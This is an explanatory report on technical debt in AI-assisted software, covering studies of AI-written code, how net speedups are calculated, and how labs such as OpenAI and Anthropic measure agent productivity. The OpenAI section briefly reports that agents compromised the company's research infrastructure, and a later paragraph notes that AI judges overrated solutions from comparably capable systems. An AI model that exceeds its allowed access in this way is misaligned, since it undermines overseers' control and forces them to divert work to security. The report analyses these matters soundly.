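Part of the contrast may arise because relative churn and defect density are both calculated by dividing by program size. If two programs each have 50 changed lines and 5 defects, but one has 1,000 lines and the other 10,000, the smaller program has ten times the relative churn and ten times the defect density. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the share of source files that had changed, which doesn't involve a count of lines, correlated with defect density almost as strongly as the share of changed lines did.

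The finding makes relative churn a useful warning that some code will need more repair, but it doesn't show that the churn caused the defects. Nagappan and Ball note that long periods of editing may indicate files that are hard to modify correctly. They counted all added and changed lines, not just early rewrites of new code. The service pack contained relatively few new features, so the relationship could be quite different in a project where agents add features quickly.

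### Debt in machine learning systems

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, so it can become hard to change even if its code is tidy. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem from their experience at Google.

Suppose the online shop has a model that flags fraudulent orders, using order value as one of its inputs. Every value was in euros before the dollar change, but the input now mixes euros and dollars, so the importance the model learned to give it is no longer right. If a developer corrects the values and retrains the model, it may also come to rely more or less on every other input. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

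Some of the debt is in the code around the model. Teams often use general-purpose machine learning packages and write glue code to get data into and out of them. A mature system may be at least 95% glue code. This code ties the system to one package and makes alternatives hard to test. The steps that prepare the data can turn into what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle. Each time a team finds a new source of information, it adds another step to collect, combine or sample data, often with another intermediate file. A fault may then appear many steps away from its cause.

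Experiments also create technical debt. The easiest way to try an idea is often to add a branch to the existing program that runs only when switched on. Each branch takes little work, but ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading company Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

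Ordinary code checks miss much of this because they examine the text of a program. In the fraud example, every function may be short, well named and free of duplication. The fault is that work on another part of the shop changed what the data means. Tools can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were much rarer. Another team might also read the model's predictions from a shared file without telling anyone, and a check of the model's code would not reveal this.

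A complexity rule may flag leftover experimental branches, but it can't distinguish an abandoned branch from one that a researcher plans to switch on tomorrow. Automated checks can also miss problems in settings. For example, a valid date range may include four days on which the system logged an input incorrectly, which only someone who knows about the fault would notice.

Sculley and colleagues do not estimate the hours lost to such debt, and they say that the metaphor provides no strict measure. They warn that a team's ability to move quickly is not evidence of low debt, because the full effects appear only over time. They suggest asking how easily the team can test a completely new algorithm at full scale, and how quickly new members can get up to speed. A team could time both and repeat the measurements every few months. If the same kind of test took two days in January and five in July,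 debt would be a plausible reason, although larger models or busier computers could also slow it down.

### Which costs to charge to a speedup

A net speedup deducts the interest on technical debt that falls within the chosen period and any time the team spends removing debt during that period.

The dollar change shows how far interest and principal can differ. Its principal is ten hours, and adding the yen took six extra hours. Suppose every further currency would also take six extra hours until someone builds the table.

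| Currencies added after the dollar | Never build the table | Build it before the yen | Build it after the yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 | 12 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 18 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours |

The principal is an upper bound on the time a team spends on a debt if the team can remove the debt before it causes extra work, does so whenever that would take less time, and has estimated the whole repair correctly. In the table example, such a team would never spend more than ten hours. It would accept six hours of interest if it expected to add only the yen, and otherwise build the table first.

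The principal is a lower bound if the team is certain to remove the debt within the period and the estimate is not too high. Any interest the team incurs before removing the debt is added to the principal, which is why building the table after the yen takes sixteen hours.

The principal often differs from the time a team eventually loses to the debt. A team that never repairs the code may spend no extra time on it, if it adds no more currencies, or it may spend far more than ten hours. The repair can also take longer if the team delays it. In about a quarter of the reports that Besker and colleagues collected, developers said existing debt had forced them to add more, though usually only a little. An automated total can also be higher or lower than the principal, and SonarQube's 2 hours and 12 minutes for the special cases did not match it.

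Before later changes are made, a team can estimate interest by multiplying the extra hours per change by the number of changes it expects. If there is a 50% chance that the shop will add the yen within a year, the expected interest is three hours. The team needs to do the same calculation for the manual version, based on that version's design. Once the team has recorded its actual upkeep hours, they already include the interest, so adding it again would count it twice.

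## Whether AI-assisted projects build up debt that slows them later

How much AI-written code slows a project later depends on whether it carries more technical debt than manual code would, and on how much the extra debt slows work. The best-known evidence comes from projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Their output rose sharply for about two months, while the complexity of their code rose and stayed high.

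### The Cursor study

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, searched GitHub for projects containing Cursor configuration files and treated the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects without such files that used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months.

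The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which makes use of projects adopting a tool at different times. A project that adopted Cursor in February 2025 can serve, until then, as a comparison for one that adopted it in October 2024. The researchers built a model from all the months in which projects had not adopted Cursor to predict what each adopter would have done without it. They then compared the prediction with what the project did, up to August 2025.

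| Measure | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |

The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors. Warnings and complexity are SonarQube's totals for the whole project. The complexity score rises when code is harder to follow, for instance because it has many conditions inside other conditions.

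The gain in output was brief. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as the model predicted, and their commits rose by 55%. After the second month, neither measure was significantly higher, but warnings and complexity remained higher. Measuring only the first month would give a speedup of at least 3, while the average over all the months after adoption is 1.29. Both figures count lines of code rather than finished work.

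Many of the extra warnings are minor. In a sample of about 195,000 warnings, new violations of naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, while new logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so part of the increase might have happened without Cursor.

### Whether the debt caused the slowdown

Output could have fallen back because the new debt slowed developers down, or because they stopped using Cursor. He and colleagues tested the first explanation with a second model, which relates the complexity or warnings in a project one month to the lines its developers add the next month. The model controls for the project's size, its recent output and whether it had adopted Cursor.

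Complexity and output affect each other, since a busy month adds complexity as well as code. The model therefore uses complexity from two and three months earlier to predict later complexity, and relates only the predicted part to output. This works only if the older values are uncorrelated with the part of later output that the model doesn't explain.

The estimated coefficients are −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings, on logarithmic scales. Doubling a project's complexity would therefore reduce the next month's lines by 39% (2 to the power of −0.718 is 0.61), and doubling the warnings would reduce them by about 33%. The study's text gives larger falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these don't match its coefficients.

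With everything else equal, Cursor multiplied the lines added by about 2.8 in this model. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its earlier level, or warnings 5.9 times. In the main analysis, complexity rose by only 41.6% and warnings by 30.3%. According to the coefficients, the rise in complexity would reduce the next month's output by 22%, and the rise in warnings by 14%. These effects overlap, so they should not be added together. A 22% loss would still matter, cutting a speedup of 2 to 1.56, but it is much too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared.

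He and colleagues also doubt that debt explains all of it. They suggest that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and gave it up. Output remained higher in months when developers edited Cursor's configuration files, and were presumably still using it. But editing these files is itself a sign of activity, so the comparison over-represents busy months.

In the second model, which allows for the size of the project, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings, and complexity is only about 9% higher. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code. If developers had written the same amount by hand, they might have ended up with nearly as many.

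There are several reasons to be careful about attributing these changes to Cursor:

- **Adoption is uncertain.** A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, not that everyone kept using it, and the comparison projects may have used Cursor without such a file. At least 382 of the adopters also showed possible signs of other AI tools. However, warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had written at least 80% of the commits, which supports the causal reading.
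- **The projects are small.** The median adopter had three contributors and 209 commits. Volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, and they may review less than a company would.
- **The match is imperfect.** Before adoption, adopters had about four times as many pull requests on average as the comparison projects. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes this less serious.
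- **The tools are old.** Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so some of the adopters began with a version that had no agent.

The rise in debt also depends on the statistical method. He et al. repeated their analysis with a method that estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and adjusts only for differences that existed before adoption. They again found a rise in lines added, but complexity was 3.8% lower after adoption and warnings were 10.5% lower, and neither change was statistically significant.

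They suggest that this method had too little data, because many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method's standard errors give an interval for complexity of about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of +41.6%. It isn't clear which of the two methods is right.

### What AI-written commits leave behind

A project's totals mix AI-written code with everything else. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, instead examined 302,579 commits whose records named one of five AI tools. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, found in a search covering January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit to see which problems it had added or removed.

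The analysis detected new problems in only 27,677 of the commits, or 9.1%. Those commits added 484,366 problems, an average of 17.5 each.

| Type of problem | Number added | Share | Common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every kind of error in one place |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that nobody defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building file paths from unchecked input |

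Code smells are signs that code will be hard to maintain, even if it works. The AI-written commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. The balance was worse for the other two types, and the commits added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of the added problems, and 105,364 of these (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project. That is about one remaining problem for every three commits across all the commits studied. If each problem took five minutes to fix, the average commit would leave less than two minutes of repair work. Like other totals from static analysis, this estimate leaves out design faults, which can take far longer to fix.

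Age made little difference to whether a problem remained. About 21% of the problems less than three months old were still there, compared with about 23% of those more than nine months old. If developers were steadily clearing a backlog, a much smaller share of the older problems should remain. Developers may notice and fix most problems within weeks and leave the rest alone, although the age groups also come from different projects and periods.

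The other 77% may not all have been repaired, because problems also counted as gone if a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 86% of the reported problems were real, and that the program correctly detected whether a problem remained about 85% of the time.

The study's main limitation is that it has no human-written commits for comparison. It shows that AI-written code adds problems, some of which last, but it doesn't show that people would have added fewer.

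Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-generated code with human code from the same projects. They looked for code with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and matched 36,855 functions and other short pieces, plus 7,471 whole files, with human code of similar length in the same language. Developers had written the human code before the project's first labelled use of AI.

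Across 77 measures, most differences in structure and complexity between AI-written and human-written code were very small. AI-written files had fewer duplicated lines (14.3%, compared with 27.6% in human-written files), mainly because people copied more code from one file to another. AI-written code also triggered fewer warnings from a security-focused analysis tool, about 10 per thousand lines compared with 14 for human-written code.

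This seems to conflict with GitClear's reports of growing duplication, but GitClear measures changes in all code over time, while Mao and colleagues compare labelled AI code with older human code in the same projects. Most of the labelled code came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than coding agents. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may check its output more carefully than others do.

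Matching code by length also hides any tendency for AI to write more lines for the same job. In the Cursor study, growth in the amount of code accounted for most of the extra warnings.

The AI-written code looked similar to the human-written code, but developers did more work on it later. The two differed little in the first week after a commit, but over 30 and 90 days developers changed the AI-written code more often, and more people worked on it. The AI commits were also slightly more likely to need a fix. A minority of commits accounted for most of this extra work. Developers may simply have used AI in parts of the project they were still building. Still, the result suggests that measures of code structure are a poor guide to how much upkeep the code will need.

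### Timing people who extend AI-assisted code

An experiment can measure the interest on technical debt more directly, by timing people as they add a feature to existing code. *Echoes of AI* did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The starting point was a Java recipe website with about 2,500 lines of code.

In the first phase, 76 developers extended the site's search function, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Because none of them had written the code they received, the experiment tests how easily a newcomer can work with it.

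The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for other code. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished solutions in the two groups had almost the same quality scores, and automated tests covered about 70% of the code in each.

A further analysis took account of developers' skill and experience with AI. It estimated that code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more. In the worked example, the manual version needs 5 hours of upkeep in the first year. If the upkeep of the AI version differed from this by the same percentages, the net speedups would be:

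| Time to extend AI-assisted code | Upkeep with AI | Net speedup after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 46% less | 2.7 hours | 1.42 |
| 12.6% less | 4.4 hours | 1.25 |
| 33% more | 6.6 hours | 1.07 |

AI saves time in all three rows, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for manual code, generally by adding another branch to the search, as in the yen example. They also simplified such functions more often, in 20% of cases compared with 9%. A single extension is too short to show which effect would be larger over several years.

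The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly with tools that suggested code or answered questions, so it provides little evidence about agents. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and people who struggled with the code may have been more likely to give up. The website was also small. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines to it, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Such differences in length could matter more in a large project that teams maintain for years than they did in one afternoon's work.

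### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested 15 agents over a longer series of changes, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the requirements changed, and the agent had to extend its own earlier solution. The agent had to make design decisions and could choose the program's internal structure, much as the online shop's agent had to decide how to handle a second currency.

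Complexity became more concentrated in a few parts of the program in 77% of the runs, and the amount of redundant code grew in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and its complexity was twice as concentrated. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less. Instructions to write good code initially reduced both problems by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate.

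This is the best evidence that agents accumulate debt if nobody intervenes. However, the best agent passed only 14.8% of the stages. The results date from March 2026, and newer agents may be better at the tasks and the design. Human projects also have reviewers, who might have prevented some of the deterioration.

The benchmark measures how the code changes, but not how much longer the next stage takes as a result. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) notes that benchmarks which carry an agent's changes forward have judged each task only by its own tests, without checking whether earlier changes made it harder. It also distinguishes between inheriting badly structured code and inheriting tests that an earlier change left failing. In a speedup figure, time spent dealing with the bad structure counts as interest on technical debt, while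 time spent repairing the fault behind the failing tests counts as rework.

### Will better agents make the debt cheap?

All these estimates value maintenance at today's cost. If future agents can repair or regenerate old code cheaply, today's debt may be much smaller than it seems. He et al. accept that future tools may solve the problems they found. They also point out that the usual complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may not suit AI-written code.

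Suppose that in two years an agent can replace the shop's special cases with a table of currencies in half an hour of a developer's time instead of ten hours. The principal is then half an hour, and the shop can clear the debt whenever it next needs to add a currency, so it hardly matters how messy the special cases are. The agent might not need to understand them if it can rewrite the payment module from a description. A team that expects this has good reason to put off repairs, because they will take less time later.

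This argument works best for code that nobody needs to change soon. If the shop adds the yen next month, it will still spend the six extra hours that the debt adds today. Rewriting the module also requires someone to know everything it should do. For example, the current code includes the fix for refunds that came out one cent short. A new version could bring that fault back unless a test covers it, and a developer would need time to check for many such details.

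#### Who does the upkeep now

So far, people appear to do most of the maintenance on code written by agents. Rahman and colleagues found 2,070 later commits that modified agents' code, and people made 1,816 of them (87.7%). *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* followed 508 agent-created files in 100 projects, and people made 1,284 of the 1,543 later commits to them (83.2%). If every commit required the same amount of work, and agents' commits took no human time, agents would be saving people only an eighth to a sixth of this maintenance work.

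Some of the agents' share isn't upkeep either. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin had modified its own code, and 14 of them continued the work of the original pull request. But for Copilot, 14 of 20 cases were later maintenance.

The study mentioned earlier, in which agents made most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests, counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues counted all follow-up pull requests over the same period and found that agents made 25.5% of those for Devin's code and 13.3% of those for the supervised agents' code. Agents may therefore do much of the early repair work while people do most of the rest.

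These shares probably overstate how much of the work people do by hand. A change written by an agent counts as human if a developer commits it under their own name. For this reason, the study of 508 files left out Codex, whose name does not appear on its commits. Counting commits that list an agent as co-author lowers the human share in Rahman and colleagues' data from 87.7% to 83.7%, but many developers don't list the agent.

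The figures may also be out of date, because both datasets cover code from 2025 and end by January 2026. In Xia and Miller's more recent data, the agents' share was nearly half. The projects and counting methods differ, so this doesn't prove the share has risen, but a rise would not be surprising.

#### Whether agents can repair a design

For technical debt to become easy to remove, agents must be able to restructure code, not just tidy it. The evidence that they can is weaker. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* cites research in which agents mostly made superficial changes when refactoring, such as adding or editing annotations, while people made a wider range of structural improvements. The finding that AI-written commits remove slightly more code smells than they add fits this pattern, because many smells have simple, local fixes.

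Developers with AI assistants also had mixed results in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, 72% of them cleaned up a tangled search function, compared with 46% of those without AI. But only 18% removed any of the program's overly complex functions, compared with 32% without AI. Replacing eleven special cases with one table is more like the second task, since it means changing how several files work together. These results come from older tools, so newer agents may still be able to restructure code with little effort.

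#### Agents pay interest too

The state of the code still matters when agents maintain it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents 33 tasks in six pairs of codebases, each with a cleaner and a messier version. The agents completed the tasks about equally often in both versions, but used fewer resources in the cleaner one. It is unclear whether these savings add up as agents maintain a project for longer.

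*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a similar problem in the files that describe a project's organisation to agents. In one case, a line pointed to an outdated folder. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, searched that folder in 12 of 20 runs, even though the bug report named the correct part of the code. Changing that one line would remove the debt, but until somebody changes it, agents that read it can lose time looking in the wrong place. Agents still completed their tasks, so success rates did not reveal the problem. They almost never mentioned where they had got the wrong location, which makes the source hard for a developer to find.

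There were only three such cases, but they show why a team that relies on agents may not notice its debt. The debt raises computing costs, which a speedup measured in human hours doesn't include.

#### What to charge for upkeep

The price of upkeep makes a large difference over long periods. In the worked example, the manual version needs 5 hours of upkeep a year and the AI version 6. If agents reduce the human hours for both versions equally, the totals after five years are:

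| Human hours of upkeep | Total without AI | Total with AI | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same every year | 37.0 | 39.3 | 0.94 |
| Halve each year | 21.7 | 20.9 | 1.04 |
| None after the first year | 17.0 | 15.3 | 1.11 |
| None at all | 12.0 | 9.3 | 1.30 |

The first row, in which AI makes the team slower over five years, suits readers who expect people to keep doing most of the upkeep. The second and third rows suit readers who expect agents to improve quickly. The last row is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the team has to do at least some upkeep before better agents arrive. Even then the speedup is only 1.30, since saving time on future upkeep can't recover the hours already spent on review and rework.

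Faster upkeep can reduce AI's advantage. If the AI version needs only 2.5 hours of upkeep a year at today's pace, the five-year speedup is 1.70. That would fall to 1.30 if upkeep took no time, because the AI version would no longer save any time on it. Anyone who discounts the future work caused by AI-written debt should also discount the future time saved by well-written AI code.

For the first year, a team can use the hours it records. For later years, it can calculate the speedup twice, once assuming upkeep takes as long as it does today and once assuming no upkeep. If AI saves time in both cases, the team can decide to use it for the change without predicting how good future agents will be. In the example above, the team does need that prediction, because AI loses a little time in the first case and clearly saves time in the second.

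## Failed, invalid and reverted experiments in AI research

An AI researcher often writes a script to test one idea, reads the result and never opens the script again. For such scripts, ease of maintenance matters much less than whether the result is right. AI companies now report on how many experiments their researchers run, but some experiments fail because of a bug, and others repeat something the company already knew. Anyone estimating a speedup from such a count first has to separate these experiments from the rest.

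### Which experiments count as output

Suppose a team that trains language models on web pages suspects that near-duplicate pages make the models worse. It trains one small model on all the pages and another on the same pages with near-duplicates removed, then compares how many test questions each answers correctly.

| Outcome | In this example | Output? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound positive result | The model trained on filtered pages is more accurate | Yes |
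| Sound negative result | The filter worked, but accuracy did not improve | Yes |
| Invalid run | A typing error disabled the filter, so both models saw the same pages | No |
| Needless repeat | A colleague's agent had already run the same comparison | No |
| Change adopted and later reverted | The team adds the filter to its main training process, then removes it because it deletes useful legal texts | The experiment may count, but the improvement does not |

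A negative result counts as output because the team can act on it. If adding a filter to the next large model would have taken three weeks, a two-day test that finds no benefit saves most of that time. Counting only positive results would make a team look slower for testing uncertain ideas, even though a test is most useful when nobody knows the answer.

Negative results vary in value. If agents make experiments so easy to run that researchers try ideas they would once have quickly dismissed, many of the extra negative results won't affect any decision. They are still sound, so they should be counted, but the count will rise faster than the team's knowledge.

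Throwaway code isn't waste either if it answered the team's question. The comparison might need 300 lines of code, which the researcher deletes ten days later. Like the planned deletion described earlier, all 300 lines count as churn but not as rework. The effort to count is the time the researcher spent getting the code to work.

### Where the sorting is hard

An invalid run can look like a negative result. When the typing error disables the filter, the two models get nearly the same score, and an agent may record "no improvement" without seeing an error message. The team then drops an idea that might have worked. Somebody has to check whether the filter removed any pages to tell the two apart, so a low recorded rate of invalid runs may only mean that nobody checked.

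Repeated experiments are difficult to classify because some are useful and others are needless. Training the same model from several random starting points shows how much its score varies by chance, so those runs are part of one sound experiment. It also makes sense to repeat a surprising result before spending a large budget on it. A repeat is needless if the team already had a result it trusted, which can easily happen when every researcher has several agents running and nobody keeps a shared record.

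Some results are correct but apply more narrowly than hoped. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If a company had adopted the method in production and then reverted it, the experiment would still count as a usable run, because the result is sound for the models tested. The company would, however, have to remove the method from its count of improvements and add the hours spent undoing it.

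A team may also discover a bug months later, after other work has relied on the result. For example, a researcher might find in June that the team's scoring program has marked some correct answers as wrong since January. If the team saved the models' answers, it can score them again, and most of the affected runs become usable with little extra work. Deciding what to do about later experiments is harder if they started from a training method that had looked good because of the faulty scores. Their results may be sound, but the team may no longer care about that method.

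The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics results on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others that same day. A comparable error in an experiment would probably take longer to find, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

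Late discoveries also make recent work look better than it is, because people have had less time to find its bugs. Studies of code survival have the same problem with recent code. A fair comparison of work from before and after a team adopts agents would count only the invalid runs that the team discovers within a fixed time of each run, such as 90 days.

### When twice the runs means 1.41 times the results

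In this invented example, a team doubles its monthly runs after adopting agents, with the same number of people working the same hours.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 60 | 120 |
| Invalid runs | 6 (10%) | 30 (25%) |
| Needless repeats | 3 (5%) | 18 (15%) |
| Usable runs | 51 | 72 |
| Runs paid for per usable run | 1.18 | 1.67 |

Usable runs rise from 51 to 72, an increase of 41% rather than the apparent doubling. If every run uses the same amount of computing, computing per usable run rises by 42%.

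The 1.41 already accounts for the time people spend debugging broken runs, because the team's total hours have not changed, so an analyst should not subtract that time again. But if researchers had made time for debugging by, for example, writing fewer papers, the analyst would need to adjust for the missing papers.

If 17 of the 51 earlier runs and 20 of the 72 later ones showed an improvement, counting only those positive results would give a factor of 1.18. That figure may interest a manager who wants to know how quickly models will improve, but it doesn't count the extra ideas the team has ruled out.

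A team short of computing power could end up worse off. If it can do only 60 runs a month, and agents cause the same shares of invalid runs and repeats, it gets 36 usable runs instead of 51, a factor of 0.71, though its researchers have more time for other work. If the team stopped every invalid run after a tenth of its planned length, computing per usable run would rise by 21% rather than 42%.

The correction can also raise the speedup. If agents reduced invalid runs to 5% and repeats stayed at 5%, the team would get 108 usable runs a month, 2.12 times as many as before. There is some evidence that agents can prevent or repair failures. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirm a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three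 days.

Anthropic also estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If such a review prevented a third of the invalid runs in the example, the team would have 82 usable runs and the factor would be 1.61. Experiments fail for different reasons than websites do, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

### What OpenAI's figures include

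In September and November 2026, OpenAI published reports on how agents affect its research. Readers can subtract very little of the debugging, discarded work and upkeep from the reports' main indicators.

| Indicator | What OpenAI reported | Can a reader subtract these costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August | No. Time spent on all three is part of the total |
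| Experiments per active experimenter | A record in August | No. The count does not separate invalid runs or repeats, or include upkeep |
| Lines of code changed | Researchers contribute code faster | No. Debugging and upkeep add changed lines, and code for discarded runs counts too |
| Unaided success on tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March | Partly. Failures and tasks that needed human help are excluded, but faults found later and upkeep are not deducted |
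| Agent use per researcher, at list prices | Median of $2,400 a day in October | No. Retries, repairs and upkeep by agents are part of the bill |

Agent runtime measures effort, so it would rise if agents spent longer failing. The Rundown AI reported that it had reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day by October, although OpenAI may have calculated this figure differently from the earlier 3.1. At the busiest point of an average day, over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working in parallel.

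The number of experiments per researcher is the closest match for the invented example. OpenAI has tracked it since January 2025 and found that it correlates with Codex use, but notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. Researchers who get more computing power can run more experiments without working any faster.

Some experiments had a purpose other than making models more capable. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and restricted how researchers could train models. For the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra class of models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Those runs may have been sound and useful, but a measure of how fast OpenAI is developing more capable models would need to count them separately.

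OpenAI lists changed lines among its research outputs in the November report. It had warned in September that the amount of code is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. Debugging inflates this measure. If an agent writes a 200-line script and then changes 50 lines to make it run, the count is 250, while an agent that got the script right the first time would score 200.

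#### What a success rate implies for time saved

Success rates are more useful because they partly account for failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates. Besides the rise from 23% to 46%, unaided success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had stopped delegating tasks that agents could not do, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved.

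Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

To see how much this matters, suppose every task would take a researcher three hours by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With these invented times, OpenAI's success rates would give:

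| Task | Unaided success | Average human hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.81 | 1.07 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 2.75 | 1.09 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.13 | 2.65 |

A failed attempt may still be useful. If it halved the time the researcher needed to finish the task, the speedup for serving code would be 1.85 instead of 1.09. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Many tasks that agents can't complete alone therefore succeed with help, but we don't know how long that help takes.

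The table also relies on researchers noticing every failure. Monitoring has a high success rate, but an agent that misses a fault in a training run could let the run continue for days, a far greater loss than half an hour spent checking.

It is also difficult to decide which experiments succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out those the agent considered uncertain. Suppose such a classifier finds 60 successes, 40 failures and 25 uncertain cases. The published success rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be from 48% to 68%, depending on how many of the uncertain cases succeeded. Experiments with subtle bugs could well be classified as uncertain, or as successes.

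#### Spending and researchers' own views

The median value of agent use rose 62% between September and October, and the value at the 90th percentile more than doubled. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says such increases could have several causes, including more activity, more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave. The figures cover the agents' own use of AI models but not the cost of the training runs they start.

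Researchers have mixed opinions of AI agents. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

That answer implies a net speedup of roughly 1.67 times per person, if 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them (1 divided by 0.6). Respondents could account for failed runs and debugging, so this estimate is more informative than a count of experiments. But they were guessing about a trade that nobody had to make. The estimate also assumes that output is proportional to headcount, and technical debt that takes longer than three months to cause trouble would hardly affect it.

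### How Anthropic's figures compare

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. Respondents may have accounted for debugging they remembered, but could not have accounted for bugs nobody had found yet.

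Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI measured different tasks in different ways, so these results don't show whose agents are better. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude judged whether the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Like OpenAI's measure, this excludes some of the work that people had to repair, but it still counts work as successful if its faults appeared after the session ended.

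AI judges may be too generous. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) reports on an experiment in which models tended to overrate solutions from systems at least as capable as themselves. Automated tests have a similar weakness. The Decoder reports that in METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates unstable, and the model is more than a year old, but the gap is large enough to justify having people check a sample of the successes.

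In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measures of how much of its research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

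IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

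A reader can't derive a net speedup from the 26%, because the index weights tasks by human working time and measures who does the work rather than how quickly or how well it is done. An experiment that Claude led would still count toward its share if the experiment turned out to be invalid. Debugging and upkeep also count, so Claude's share could rise because it had taken over more repairs, including repairs to its own code.

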